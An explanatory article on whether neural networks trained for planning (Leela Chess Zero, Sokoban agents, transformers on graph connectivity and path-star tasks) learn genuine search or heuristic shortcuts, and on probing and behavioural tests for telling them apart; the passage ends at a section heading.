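# Learned heuristic shortcuts in neural planning and search: the evidence and how to inspect them

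## What is a heuristic shortcut in planning?

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Navigation systems plan routes, and chess programs plan lines of play. Most classical programs solve such problems by search, which means generating alternative sequences, comparing where each leads, and choosing among them. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, to do the same tasks. Some of these networks pick good moves although nobody gave them a search procedure.

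Such a network may have learned to run something like a search internally. It may instead have learned a heuristic shortcut, a rule that replaces the computation the task calls for, works on typical cases and fails on identifiable others. It may also combine the two. The network's moves alone seldom show which it has learned, because a good shortcut and a real search choose the same moves on typical cases.

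### States, actions and the search tree

A planning problem has a set of states, a set of actions that lead from one state to another, a starting state and one or more goal states. *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues, 2022) treats a planning problem as a graph in which states are points, possible transitions are arrows with costs, and a plan is a path of arrows from the start to a goal. A transition model is whatever represents those arrows by specifying which state follows from a given state and action.

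Sokoban is a common example in planning research. A worker in a walled warehouse must push every box onto a target square. The worker can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. A state is the position of the worker and all the boxes, and the four actions are up, down, left and right.

The possible futures from the starting state form a search tree, with the start as its root and four branches leaving each state. After 10 steps the tree holds just over a million sequences. After 50 steps it holds 4^50, or about 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about forty trillion years to check them all. Fifty steps is a realistic horizon for this puzzle, since *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that one trained network's internal plan predicts its actions about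 that far ahead.

The tree overstates the difficulty because many sequences end in the same state. Moving left then right, for example, often changes nothing. On an open floor of 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and a worker can stand in at most about 38 million arrangements, so a program that recognises repeated states has far fewer than 10^30 possibilities to search. But a fifth box raises the bound to roughly 450 million, and computer scientists know of no method that solves large Sokoban levels quickly in general.

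### Guiding a search with an estimate

The usual remedy is to examine promising states first. A heuristic function is a cheap estimate of how far a state is from the goal, or of how good it is, which a program uses to guide a search. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave the idea its standard form in an algorithm named A* (pronounced "A-star"). For each state n, A* computes

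f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic estimate of the cost still to come. The algorithm keeps an "open" list of states that it has reached and not yet expanded. At every round it takes the state with the smallest f from the list. If that state is a goal, it stops. Otherwise it expands the state, which means generating all its successors, and puts them on the list with their own values of f. When it finds a cheaper way to a state it has already met, it lowers that state's g.

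Their example was a road map, where h can be the airline distance to the destination. No road between two cities is shorter than the straight line between them, so this h never overestimates the remaining cost. A heuristic function with this property is now called admissible. (The 1968 paper applied the word to the algorithm, which was admissible if it always found a cheapest path.) Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a cheapest path if h never overestimates. Suppose A* were about to accept a goal reached by a path that costs more than the best one. Some state on the best path would still be on the open list, with a correct g. Since h does not overestimate, that state's f would be no higher than the cost of the best path, and hence lower than the goal's f. A* would therefore have taken that state before the goal.

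An h of zero everywhere is also admissible, and with it the algorithm works outward from the start in order of path cost. Uniform-cost search sorts its list by g, greedy best-first search by h, and A* by g + h, according to lecture slides from UC Irvine. An admissible estimate closer to the true cost generally lets A* expand fewer states and still find a lowest-cost path.

Chess and Go programs guide their searches with two learned functions. A policy maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the eventual outcome from a state, such as the chance of winning. Slides from the University of Alberta (2024) describe the policy as a move generator and the value function as an evaluation of the state, which together shape how the search tree grows. The programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats one routine many times. Starting from the root,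 the program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new state there, estimates how good it is, and passes the estimate back to every state on that path. When the search ends, the program plays the move at the root with the best record.

Older versions estimated the value at the edge of the tree with a rollout, playing random moves until the game ended. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017) instead used a value network for tree search on Sokoban, trained on 100 million examples from an agent that could solve close to 60% of episodes without searching. A value function shortens the tree because the program can stop after, say, ten steps and use the estimate. A policy narrows the tree by letting the program ignore useless actions. If it ignores two of the four actions at every step, 4^50 sequences become 2^50,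 about 10^15.

*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) reports that tree search with 25 simulations per move had a success rate in Sokoban of about 30% with a learned value function alone, and about 65% with a learned policy as well. The second system also used a different rule for selecting branches, so the 35-point difference is the combined effect of both changes.

### A dead end on a small grid

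A sound estimate can still mislead a program. In the grid below, S is the start, G is the goal, and each # is a wall. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right and adds 1 to the path length.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  #  G
```

A greedy searcher looks only at the neighbouring cells and always steps to the one with the smallest straight-line distance to G. The cell to the right of S is 3 units from G, and the cell above S is √17, or about 4.1, units away, so the searcher goes right. A second step right leaves it 2 units from G with walls ahead and above, and it can only step back. From there, the neighbour closest to G is the dead end it has just left, so it moves back and forth between these two cells forever.

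Fürnkranz's lecture slides, *Informed Search*, show the same failure on a road map of Romania. A greedy search from Iasi to Fagaras goes to Neamt rather than Vaslui, because Neamt is closer to Fagaras in a straight line. It then goes back to Iasi and on to Neamt again.

Straight-line distance is admissible on the grid because it never overestimates the remaining distance. At the far end of the corridor, it gives 2 when the true distance is 10 steps. A* with this estimate enters the same dead end. It expands S, with f = 0 + 4, and then wastes two expansions on the corridor cells, because the estimate gives them a lower f (1 + 3 and 2 + 2) than the cell above S (1 + 4.1). When the corridor yields nothing new, A* expands the cell above S, which is still on the open list, then goes round the top of the wall and reaches G in 8 steps, the shortest route.

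The straight-line estimate is a heuristic function when a search uses it to decide what to examine first, and the search corrects its errors. It is a heuristic shortcut when it alone decides the move, with nothing to correct it. Even an estimate that sometimes overshoots is fairly harmless inside A*. Chrestien and colleagues point out that the algorithm still finds a plan if one exists, though the plan may not be optimal.

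A network trained only on grids whose obstacles are isolated single blocks could learn to step to the free cell nearest the goal. This rule solves every such grid, because a searcher can always go around a single block. The network would therefore have a perfect record in training, but it would fail on the grid above and, predictably, on other grids with a pocket of wall facing the start. Without this predictable region of failure, the rule would be an efficient solution rather than a shortcut in the sense used here.

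### Look-ahead and search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes heuristics from look-ahead and search in a study of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built around a neural network. A heuristic responds to the current board, for example by playing a knight fork because of its geometry. Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. Search also requires comparing several lines of play, so a network could look ahead without searching. The study did not test whether Leela makes such comparisons.

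In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that his team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. He described two algorithms that would fit that broader description. A network could start from a desirable checkmate and work out what has to happen now to prepare for it. Or it could take several candidate moves, find good follow-ups to each, and use them to judge the candidates. Only the second is clearly a search. One can also imagine a network that follows a single attractive line and, if the line turns out badly, uses a rule of thumb to choose a safe-looking move instead. That network looks ahead without ever comparing two futures. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela's network considers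 multiple move sequences, which brings it somewhat closer to search.

What a full search needs can be stated more exactly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four components:

1. a representation of states;
2. a transition model, which gives the states reachable from the current one;
3. a rule for which state to expand next;
4. a value function that picks the plan once the search ends.

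Familiar algorithms differ mostly in the last two. The comparison below follows theirs and includes Stockfish, a leading chess engine; AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself; and MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned transition model.

| Algorithm | What decides the next expansion | What decides the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Path cost so far plus heuristic estimate | Actual cost of the completed path |
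| Stockfish | Rules for ordering moves and pruning branches | A learned evaluation of the positions where the search stops |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | A formula that combines the policy with values passed back from earlier simulations | Values passed back to the root |

The list is useful because a network can have some of the components without the others. For example, the greedy searcher on the grid has states and a one-step transition model, but it compares single steps rather than sequences of steps. Evidence that a network represents future states is evidence for only some of the components, so showing that it searches requires evidence of the others too.

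### Two kinds of neural planner

How much of this machinery a network has to learn depends on how its designers use it. In some planners, the network only supplies estimates to a search program that people wrote. Chrestien and colleagues built one for Sokoban and for mazes with teleports. Their network takes in a state and returns a single number, which ordinary A* uses as h. Earlier work had mostly trained such networks to predict the number of remaining steps as accurately as possible. But the order in which A* expands states depends only on how they rank, so Chrestien and colleagues trained their network to rank states on the best path ahead of the others. In some of their tests, this halved the number of states A* had to expand. It also avoided a problem with dead ends. A state from which no solution exists should have an infinite estimate, which a network cannot learn to output, but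 ranking does not require that number. Anyone can inspect the search in this kind of planner by printing the open list to see which alternatives the program considered.

In the other arrangement, the network chooses the action itself, without an external search program. Any planning then happens within the network's computation.

A neural network receives its input, such as a chess position, as a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the resulting numbers to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. In the simplest case, the amount of computation is also fixed, so a position with one legal move gets as many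 operations as one a grandmaster would study for an hour.

Activations encode what the network has computed about its input. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so after every layer a chess position is represented by a list of 49,152 numbers. This list, or vector, is a point in a space with 49,152 dimensions, called the network's latent space. "Latent" means that the space is internal and nobody specified what its directions represent. If the network represents a future move, the representation must be somewhere in these activations, and researchers look for it by reading or overwriting them.

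Leela can serve as either kind of planner. The full engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses its network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and had the network play from one forward pass per position. The network still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a public chess site, which is why what happens inside that pass is interesting.

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed in 2025 also acts alone, but it has a memory. Its three layers run three times before each action, making nine layers of computation in sequence. The final activations pass to two small output stages, one for the policy and one for the value function. Most of the internal activations carry over to the next step of the game, so a plan can take shape over several steps, whereas the chess network in Jenner's experiments starts afresh at every position.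 Neither network contains an open list that can be printed.

### A matter of degree

Such a network can both search and use shortcuts. At one extreme, a lookup table stores the right action for every state and computes nothing. For the small grid, it would need ten entries, one for each open cell other than the goal. For a Sokoban level with four boxes, it could need up to 38 million, and a level with different walls would need a new table. At the other extreme, a brute-force search with no heuristics stores only the rules and the test for the goal. It works on any level given enough time, but long plans take more time to find than is available.

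A* covers much of the range between exhaustive search and following a heuristic directly, depending on the accuracy of h, its estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. With h = 0, it must explore every cheaper path before it reaches the goal. With a perfect h, it goes straight to the goal, apart from ties. Between these extremes, a more accurate estimate reduces the amount of search. A trained network could also combine search and heuristics in any proportion, and the proportion could vary by input. For example, it might compare three lines in a sharp chess position but choose a move in a quiet position by pattern recognition alone.

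In the interview with Filan, Jenner said his guess was that some look-ahead is always running in Leela, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely, and that it matters less where heuristics have already settled the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same engine, found that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override what the look-ahead has found.

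## Why would a network learn a shortcut instead of searching?

A network might learn a shortcut for at least three reasons. The problem may be too hard for any program to solve quickly. It may be easy, but need more computation than one forward pass provides. Or the network may be large enough to carry out a correct method, but training leads it to a shortcut anyway. The common explanation, that exact search is intractable and so a network can only approximate it, doesn't distinguish between these causes. The distinction matters because a larger network can make up for a shortage of computation, but it doesn't correct a misleading training signal, and no network design makes a hard problem easy.

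### Hard problems and small levels

Sokoban is thought to be hard because it has been proved PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for solving Sokoban would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists think that no such method exists.

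Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, in a paper that *PSPACE-completeness of Pulling Blocks to Reach a Goal* (2020) dates to 1998. He showed how to build a Sokoban level that mimics a Turing machine with limited memory (a simple mathematical model of a computer), so that solving the level amounts to working out what the machine does. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives another proof, which builds levels from small arrangements of blocks that behave like the logical operations AND and OR. This proof shows that Sokoban remains PSPACE-complete even without fixed walls inside the level.

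Both proofs concern levels of growing size, so "quickly" here describes how running time increases as levels get larger. The theorem doesn't limit how fast a program can solve levels of one fixed size. For example, four interchangeable boxes in a level with an 8-by-8 interior can occupy the 64 squares in C(64,4) = 635,376 ways, and the worker can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares. That makes at most 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560 states, and fewer if there are inner walls. A program that marks each visited state with one bit needs less than 5 megabytes for the marks. At a million states a second, it would visit every state in under 40 seconds.

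The problem becomes hard as the level grows. A 16-by-16 interior with 16 boxes has the same density of boxes, but the same calculation gives about 2.4 × 10^27 states, which would take the program about 77 trillion years.

An ordinary program can therefore do an exact search of the small level with little computation, but a small network can't do one in a single forward pass. The program takes millions of steps and has to remember which states it has visited. The chess network described earlier has only 15 layers and passes 49,152 numbers from each layer to the next. Even at 32 bits each, those numbers hold about 1.6 million bits, one twenty-fourth of what the marks for visited states would take. This rules out only exhaustive search, since a search with a good heuristic function might examine a few hundred states.

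### What fits in one forward pass

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out how much exact computation a network of a given depth can do on graph connectivity, a much easier problem than planning. The input is a set of nodes and the edges between them, and the task is to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. An ordinary program follows edges outward from each node and marks what it reaches, which takes negligible time on a graph of 20 nodes. Planning contains the same question, because a plan exists exactly when a path leads from the start to a goal. But the connectivity network receives the whole graph, while a Sokoban network receives one state and has to work out which others follow.

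The networks in the study are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their input has one position for each node. Their layers use attention, in which each position computes a score for every other position and takes in information from those with high scores.

Matrix powering is an exact method for finding which nodes in a graph are connected. The graph's adjacency matrix, A, has one row and one column for each node. It has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and a 1 on the diagonal so that each node counts as its own neighbour. The entry for nodes i and j in the power A^k then counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where a step may also stay in place. This entry is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k steps apart. In a graph of 20 nodes, no shortest path is longer than 19 steps, so two nodes are connected exactly when their entry in A^19 is positive.

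A transformer can take these powers three at a time. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified version, the Disentangled Transformer, which stores each layer's output beside the earlier activations instead of adding it to them. Each layer computes

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

where n is the number of nodes, h is the table of activations with one row for each node, hᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations enter the product three times. If h contains A^m, and W is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the output contains A^m · A^m · A^m = A^(3m). Each layer thus triples the distance covered, and L layers cover 3^L steps.

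With L = 2 the limit is 9 steps, as in a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 10. At first, node 1's row has marks only for nodes 1 and 2. In the first layer, node 1 gets a positive score with node 3 because both rows have a mark for node 2. Node 1 therefore takes in node 3's row, which includes node 4. Every node now has marks for all nodes up to 3 steps away. In the second layer, nodes 1 and 7 both have a mark for node 4, so node 1 takes in node 7's row, which extends to node 10. If the chain had an eleventh node, node 1 could not reach it in two layers, because the nearest node with a mark for node 11 would be node 8, which shares no marks with node 1.

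Ye and colleagues state the result in terms of a graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. An L-layer Disentangled Transformer can correctly tell whether any two nodes are connected in every graph of diameter up to 3^L. They also proved that no choice of nonnegative weights does better. Suppose some layer gives a positive score to two nodes in separate pieces of a graph. Without negative weights, later layers can't cancel the error, and some graph contains both this error and a path of 3^L + 1 steps. If no layer ever makes such an error, the distance over which the network can detect a connection at most triples with each layer, so it misses pairs that are 3^L + 1 steps apart.

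The proof of the upper limit applies to graphs of at least (7/3) · 3^L + 2 nodes, which is 23 for two layers, and does not rule out that negative weights could extend the range. When Ye and colleagues trained networks with no restriction on the weights, those with two and three layers were still reliable only up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9.

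Width is a greater obstacle than depth for a puzzle like Sokoban. Seven layers already cover 2,187 steps, but matrix powering gives every state its own row and column, so the table for the 8-by-8 level with four boxes would have more than 10^15 entries.

### A shortcut on an easy problem

Two separate chains of ten nodes have a diameter of 9, so a two-layer transformer has enough computation to get them right. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, using each graph once. Each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of an edge, and there are roughly 10^57 possible graphs. On new random graphs, the networks almost always got every pair of nodes right.

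Accuracy fell to nearly zero on two chains of ten nodes and on two cliques of ten nodes, even though an edge directly connects every pair of nodes in a clique. An extensive search over training settings did not help, and neither did adding layers.

Hardness cannot explain this failure, because connectivity is an easy problem. A lack of computation cannot explain it either, because these test graphs are within the range of two layers. What remains is the effect of training, and Ye and colleagues traced it in the weights of the Disentangled Transformer. The right answer does not depend on how one numbers the nodes. If every layer respects this symmetry and no weight is negative, each layer's weights must have the form

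W = A⊗I + B⊗J

A and B are small tables of coefficients (this A is not the adjacency matrix), I is the identity matrix, and J is a matrix of ones. The symbol ⊗ means that each coefficient multiplies its own copy of I or J. The networks trained without these constraints also came close to this form.

The A⊗I part performs matrix powering. It gives two nodes a positive score when their rows have a mark in common, as in the chain above. The B⊗J part sums each node's row and multiplies the two sums. In the first layer, the sum reflects the node's degree (its number of edges), so two nodes get a high score when both have many edges, wherever those edges lead.

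Degree is a good clue to connectivity on the training graphs. Nodes have 1.5 edges on average, and about four of the 20 have none. Nodes with several edges usually belong to the same large piece. In a graph made of two separate cliques, however, every node has nine edges, so the rule wrongly treats the cliques as connected. In two separate chains, the inner nodes all have two edges, so their degrees don't show which chain they are on. The rule is a heuristic shortcut in the full sense because we can predict which graphs it will fail on.

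### How the data selects the method

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Ye and colleagues calculated how the loss changes when the B⊗J part grows:

change in loss = α · average of [ sum of D over unconnected pairs − sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs ]

D is the amount by which B⊗J raises a pair's score, φ is the network's current probability that the pair is connected, and α is a positive constant. Training strengthens the shortcut if the result is negative and weakens it if the result is positive.

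The fraction (1 − φ)/φ produces two phases of training. Early on, the network gives connected pairs low probabilities. At φ = 0.1 the fraction is 9, so one connected pair counts as much as nine unconnected pairs with the same D. Both parts of the weights grow, because both raise the scores of connected pairs. In a one-layer network trained on 8-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. Then φ approaches 1 for the easy pairs. At φ = 0.99 the fraction is about 0.01, so 99 connected pairs balance one unconnected pair.

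From then on, the outcome depends on the training graphs. In a two-layer network, matrix powering gives a connected pair 10 steps apart a score of zero however long training continues, so the fraction stays large and the loss keeps reinforcing the shortcut. Graphs in several pieces, each of diameter 9 or less, have the opposite effect, because matrix powering detects their connected pairs and the shortcut only adds false connections. With enough of these graphs, B shrinks to zero.

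The proof of this last step assumes non-negative weights of the form above, and that the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones when training settles. The second assumption can't be checked from the training data in advance, so the argument relies heavily on the experiments.

Experiments that restrict the training graphs support this explanation well. Ye and colleagues retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer on the same task using only random graphs of diameter 9 or less, and this time it generalised to two chains and to two cliques. In the one-layer Disentangled Transformer, a similar restriction raised the share of the weights due to A⊗I to nearly 100%. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, and the network remained perfect on two chains as long as that share stayed above roughly 90%.

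Besides leaving out long paths, the training data needs to include graphs right at the network's limit. A one-layer network can cover 3 steps. When Ye and colleagues trained it on graphs of diameter up to 2, it solved short chains but failed on longer ones that were still within its range. With diameters up to 4, it struggled on both. A maximum of 3 worked best. This may be why extra layers did not help the original networks. Three layers cover 27 steps, more than any 20-node graph requires, so no training graph would have reached the limit.

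The remedy is easy to apply to random graphs because a program can measure every graph's diameter before training. It is less clear how to measure the search depth that a chess position requires.

### When the answer gives itself away

A network can still learn a shortcut from data within its range if the training procedure reveals too much of the answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this for models that write their answers one token (a unit of text such as a word or a number) at a time. In use, such a model reads its own earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. In training, it usually reads the correct earlier tokens instead, a procedure called teacher forcing.

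Their test is a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length radiate from one starting node. The model receives the edges in random order, followed by the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and it has to write out the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
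4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

If the start is 4 and the goal is 7, the answer is 4 8 2 7. The simplest method is to work backwards. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, the only edge into 2 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 4. Each step is a single look-up with no alternatives to compare. The model therefore has to look ahead, because it must find the later nodes before it can write the first step, but it doesn't have to search.

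Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to fit most of the answer. To predict 2, the model reads the correct 8 and looks for the edge that starts there, and it predicts 7 from 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only on the first step from the start, which is the only step that requires a plan because the model must choose among 8, 9 and 5.

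Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn about the path as a whole only from the first step, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little. Working backwards chains several look-ups together, and an error in any of them makes the result wrong. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, it would face 10^5 combinations, and only the fully correct one would predict the first step better than chance, so training would not reward a partly correct chain. They acknowledge that this reasoning can fail, for instance if the model tends to repeat the same operation at every step and so has only ten possibilities to try.

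Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs for each graph shape: a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On graphs with two, five and ten arms, all three models did about as well as choosing an arm at random. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so the models failed in distribution, unlike the connectivity networks. To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The models followed that arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

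The result changed under two other training methods. In reversed training, the model learns to output the path from the goal back to the start, so each node is determined by the one before it. Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The results below are percentages for GPT-2 Large, and arm lengths include the start.

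| Training | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

The success of reversed training shows that the model can do the backward look-ups when it writes each one down. Teacherless training provides stronger evidence about planning, because the model has to work out the path internally before it writes the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan tracked the model's progress on one of these graphs, it became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it were learning to work backwards. But teacherless training is unreliable. It failed on the longest arms and on the graph with the most arms. The small transformer succeeded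 only on the simplest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them.

In the last row of the table, the model has only the first step to predict, so it has nothing to copy, and it still does no better than chance. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat does harm because the model learns to predict the later nodes by copying, when training on those nodes could have helped it learn to find the full path.

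### Replies and attempted fixes

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with smaller transformers and ten times as many training graphs, and found the same failure. He also found that predicting the first step alone is no easier, but he interpreted this differently, asking why the goal is not enough when it is the only guidance the model has. Part of his answer was that the input format makes the graph hard to represent. Shuffling the edges scatters each arm across the input. The models in these experiments also process each token using only the tokens before it, so when the goal comes after the graph, what the model computes while processing the edges can't depend on the goal.

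He varied both features of the input and kept teacher forcing throughout. The figures below are the percentages of 11 training runs that learned the task with five-node arms.

| Order of edges | Position of the goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm in order | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
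| Each arm in order | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Teacher forcing alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which also depends on how the input presents the graph. It is less certain that the successful models learned to follow paths. When each arm is listed in order and all arms have the same length, the correct first step always appears a fixed number of tokens before the goal in the list. A model could learn to copy the token at that position without following any edges, which would be another shortcut.

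Frydenlund also tried training on several copies of each graph with different goals, which encourages the model to attend to the goal. This raised the success rate for four arms from 9% to 91% when each arm was listed in order and the goal came after the graph, but the rate stayed at zero when the edges were shuffled. Letting the part of the model that reads the graph use both earlier and later tokens also did not solve the shuffled task by itself, although he reports that a model built entirely this way learns the task consistently in some settings.

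*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) later added exposure bias to the list of failures. A model that has read only correct tokens in training must rely on its own in use, where one mistake can lead to others. On path-star graphs this is at most a side effect. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a model the correct first step and let it continue alone, its accuracy hardly dropped, even on paths of 40 nodes. The model makes the decisive error at the first step, before it has read any of its own tokens.

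It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond these graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they note that a model that had already seen step-by-step path-finding might manage the task. On three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than teacher forcing, which suggests that some copying occurs there too. Their conjecture that models trained on novels with teacher forcing will write poorly planned plots remains untested.

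A network that outputs a single chess or Sokoban move has no partial answer to copy, so it is more like the model trained only on the first step, which learned nothing useful. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the first step is easy to learn when only one node separates the start from the goal, but they kept the length of the arms fixed within each experiment, so their models never trained on short versions of the problem. Games and puzzles do include many short problems, such as a checkmate in one move or a box next to its target. These may help a network, which could learn them before longer ones. Transformers trained on other kinds of graph do learn recognisable path-finding algorithms, so the path-star result does not show that next-token training always leads to a shortcut.

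## How can one inspect what a planning network computes?

Researchers can study a trained planner from outside, by choosing its inputs and watching its moves, or from inside, by reading and changing its activations and weights. Tests from outside are easy to run, but they support the weakest claims, because very different computations can produce the same moves. Reading activations shows what information a network holds, and changing them shows whether the network uses that information. Studying the weights can show how the network computes its answer.

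### Testing behaviour

Researchers can give a network with memory, such as the Sokoban network described earlier, extra time to compute before it acts. They show it the same position several times, discard the actions it outputs, and then let it play. If the network is searching, the extra steps should help it solve levels it would otherwise fail, especially those with long solutions. If it uses a shortcut that chooses a move directly from the board, it should give the same move however many times it is shown the position.

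Extra steps help the Sokoban network, but they would also help some shortcuts. If a network's layers connect only neighbouring squares, information about a distant wall takes several steps to arrive, so a rule of thumb that depends on that wall improves with more steps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found no correlation between thinking time and the number of states that A* expands on the same level. This counts against a search that resembles A*, though they note that the network could be searching with a different heuristic.

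Researchers can also test the network on larger problems. A search procedure works on levels of any size, given enough time, while a rule fitted to small levels may break on larger ones. But an exact method can fail on large problems too. The two-layer connectivity networks in the previous section could only reach 9 steps, even when they used matrix powering. The output stage of the Sokoban network only accepts a grid of one fixed size, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace it with small trained classifiers before they could try bigger levels, and a failure on those levels might come from the classifiers. Success is ambiguous too, because a simple rule like stepping to the free cell nearest the goal works on a grid of any size if the obstacles are isolated blocks.

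Counterexamples are more informative. The researcher states a suspected shortcut precisely enough to predict where it will fail and what wrong answer it will give, then builds that case. For example, researchers tested the degree rule in graph connectivity with a graph made of two separate cliques. If the network gives the predicted wrong answer, that is much better evidence of the shortcut than a mere failure, which could have many causes. A correct answer rules out only the suspected shortcut, and a network that searches in some positions and follows a rule in others may still pass.

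### Reading activations with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on a Sokoban network of the same design as Taufeeque's. For every square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square (up, down, left or right), or that it never would. They got the correct labels by letting the agent play each level and recording what it did.

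The network's memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer. If g is that list of numbers, the probe computes a score for each answer k,

score(k) = w_k · g

where w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Five answers need only 160 weights, which leaves the probe little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy is a poor measure. If 80% of squares have that label, a probe that always predicts "never" is 80% accurate even though it ignores its input. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each label, F1 combines precision P (how often the probe is right when it predicts that label) and recall R (the fraction of squares with that label that it finds) as 2PR/(P + R), and the macro score averages F1 over the labels. The probe that always predicts "never" gets 0.89 for that label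 and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.18.

A good probe score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a probe of the same form trained on the raw input. If the raw-input probe does as well, the information was already easy to read from the board. When the probes see only one square, the network probe has an advantage, because the raw square shows only its own contents, while the network's activations there may hold information from the whole board. Bush and colleagues therefore also gave the probes a 3-by-3 patch of squares. The raw-input probe improved considerably and the network probe hardly at all, which suggests that the network stores the relevant information in its activations at the square itself.

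Another baseline is a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The copy also mixes information from different squares, so the comparison isolates what training added. Jenner and colleagues reported that probes predicted a chess move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on a random copy.

A network that searches should represent the line of moves it will follow, the lines it rejects, and some estimate of how good each is. A network that relies on a shortcut needs to represent only features of the current board. Finding the chosen line in the activations doesn't show which kind of network it is, because a good description of the board can be enough to predict future moves. For example, if the activations encode that nothing stands between a box and the target on its right, a probe can learn to predict "right" even though the network has no plan. Neither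 baseline rules out this explanation for a probe's success.

The network may also not use what the probe finds. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict which box the agent would move next with an F1 of 74%, but when they edited the activations to change that prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases. The probed quantity may be a by-product of something the network does use, or the network may keep a second copy that the edit missed. In chess, Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the activations with probes, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information mattered.

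A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two chess squares, because the attention mechanism they were studying compares squares the same way.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

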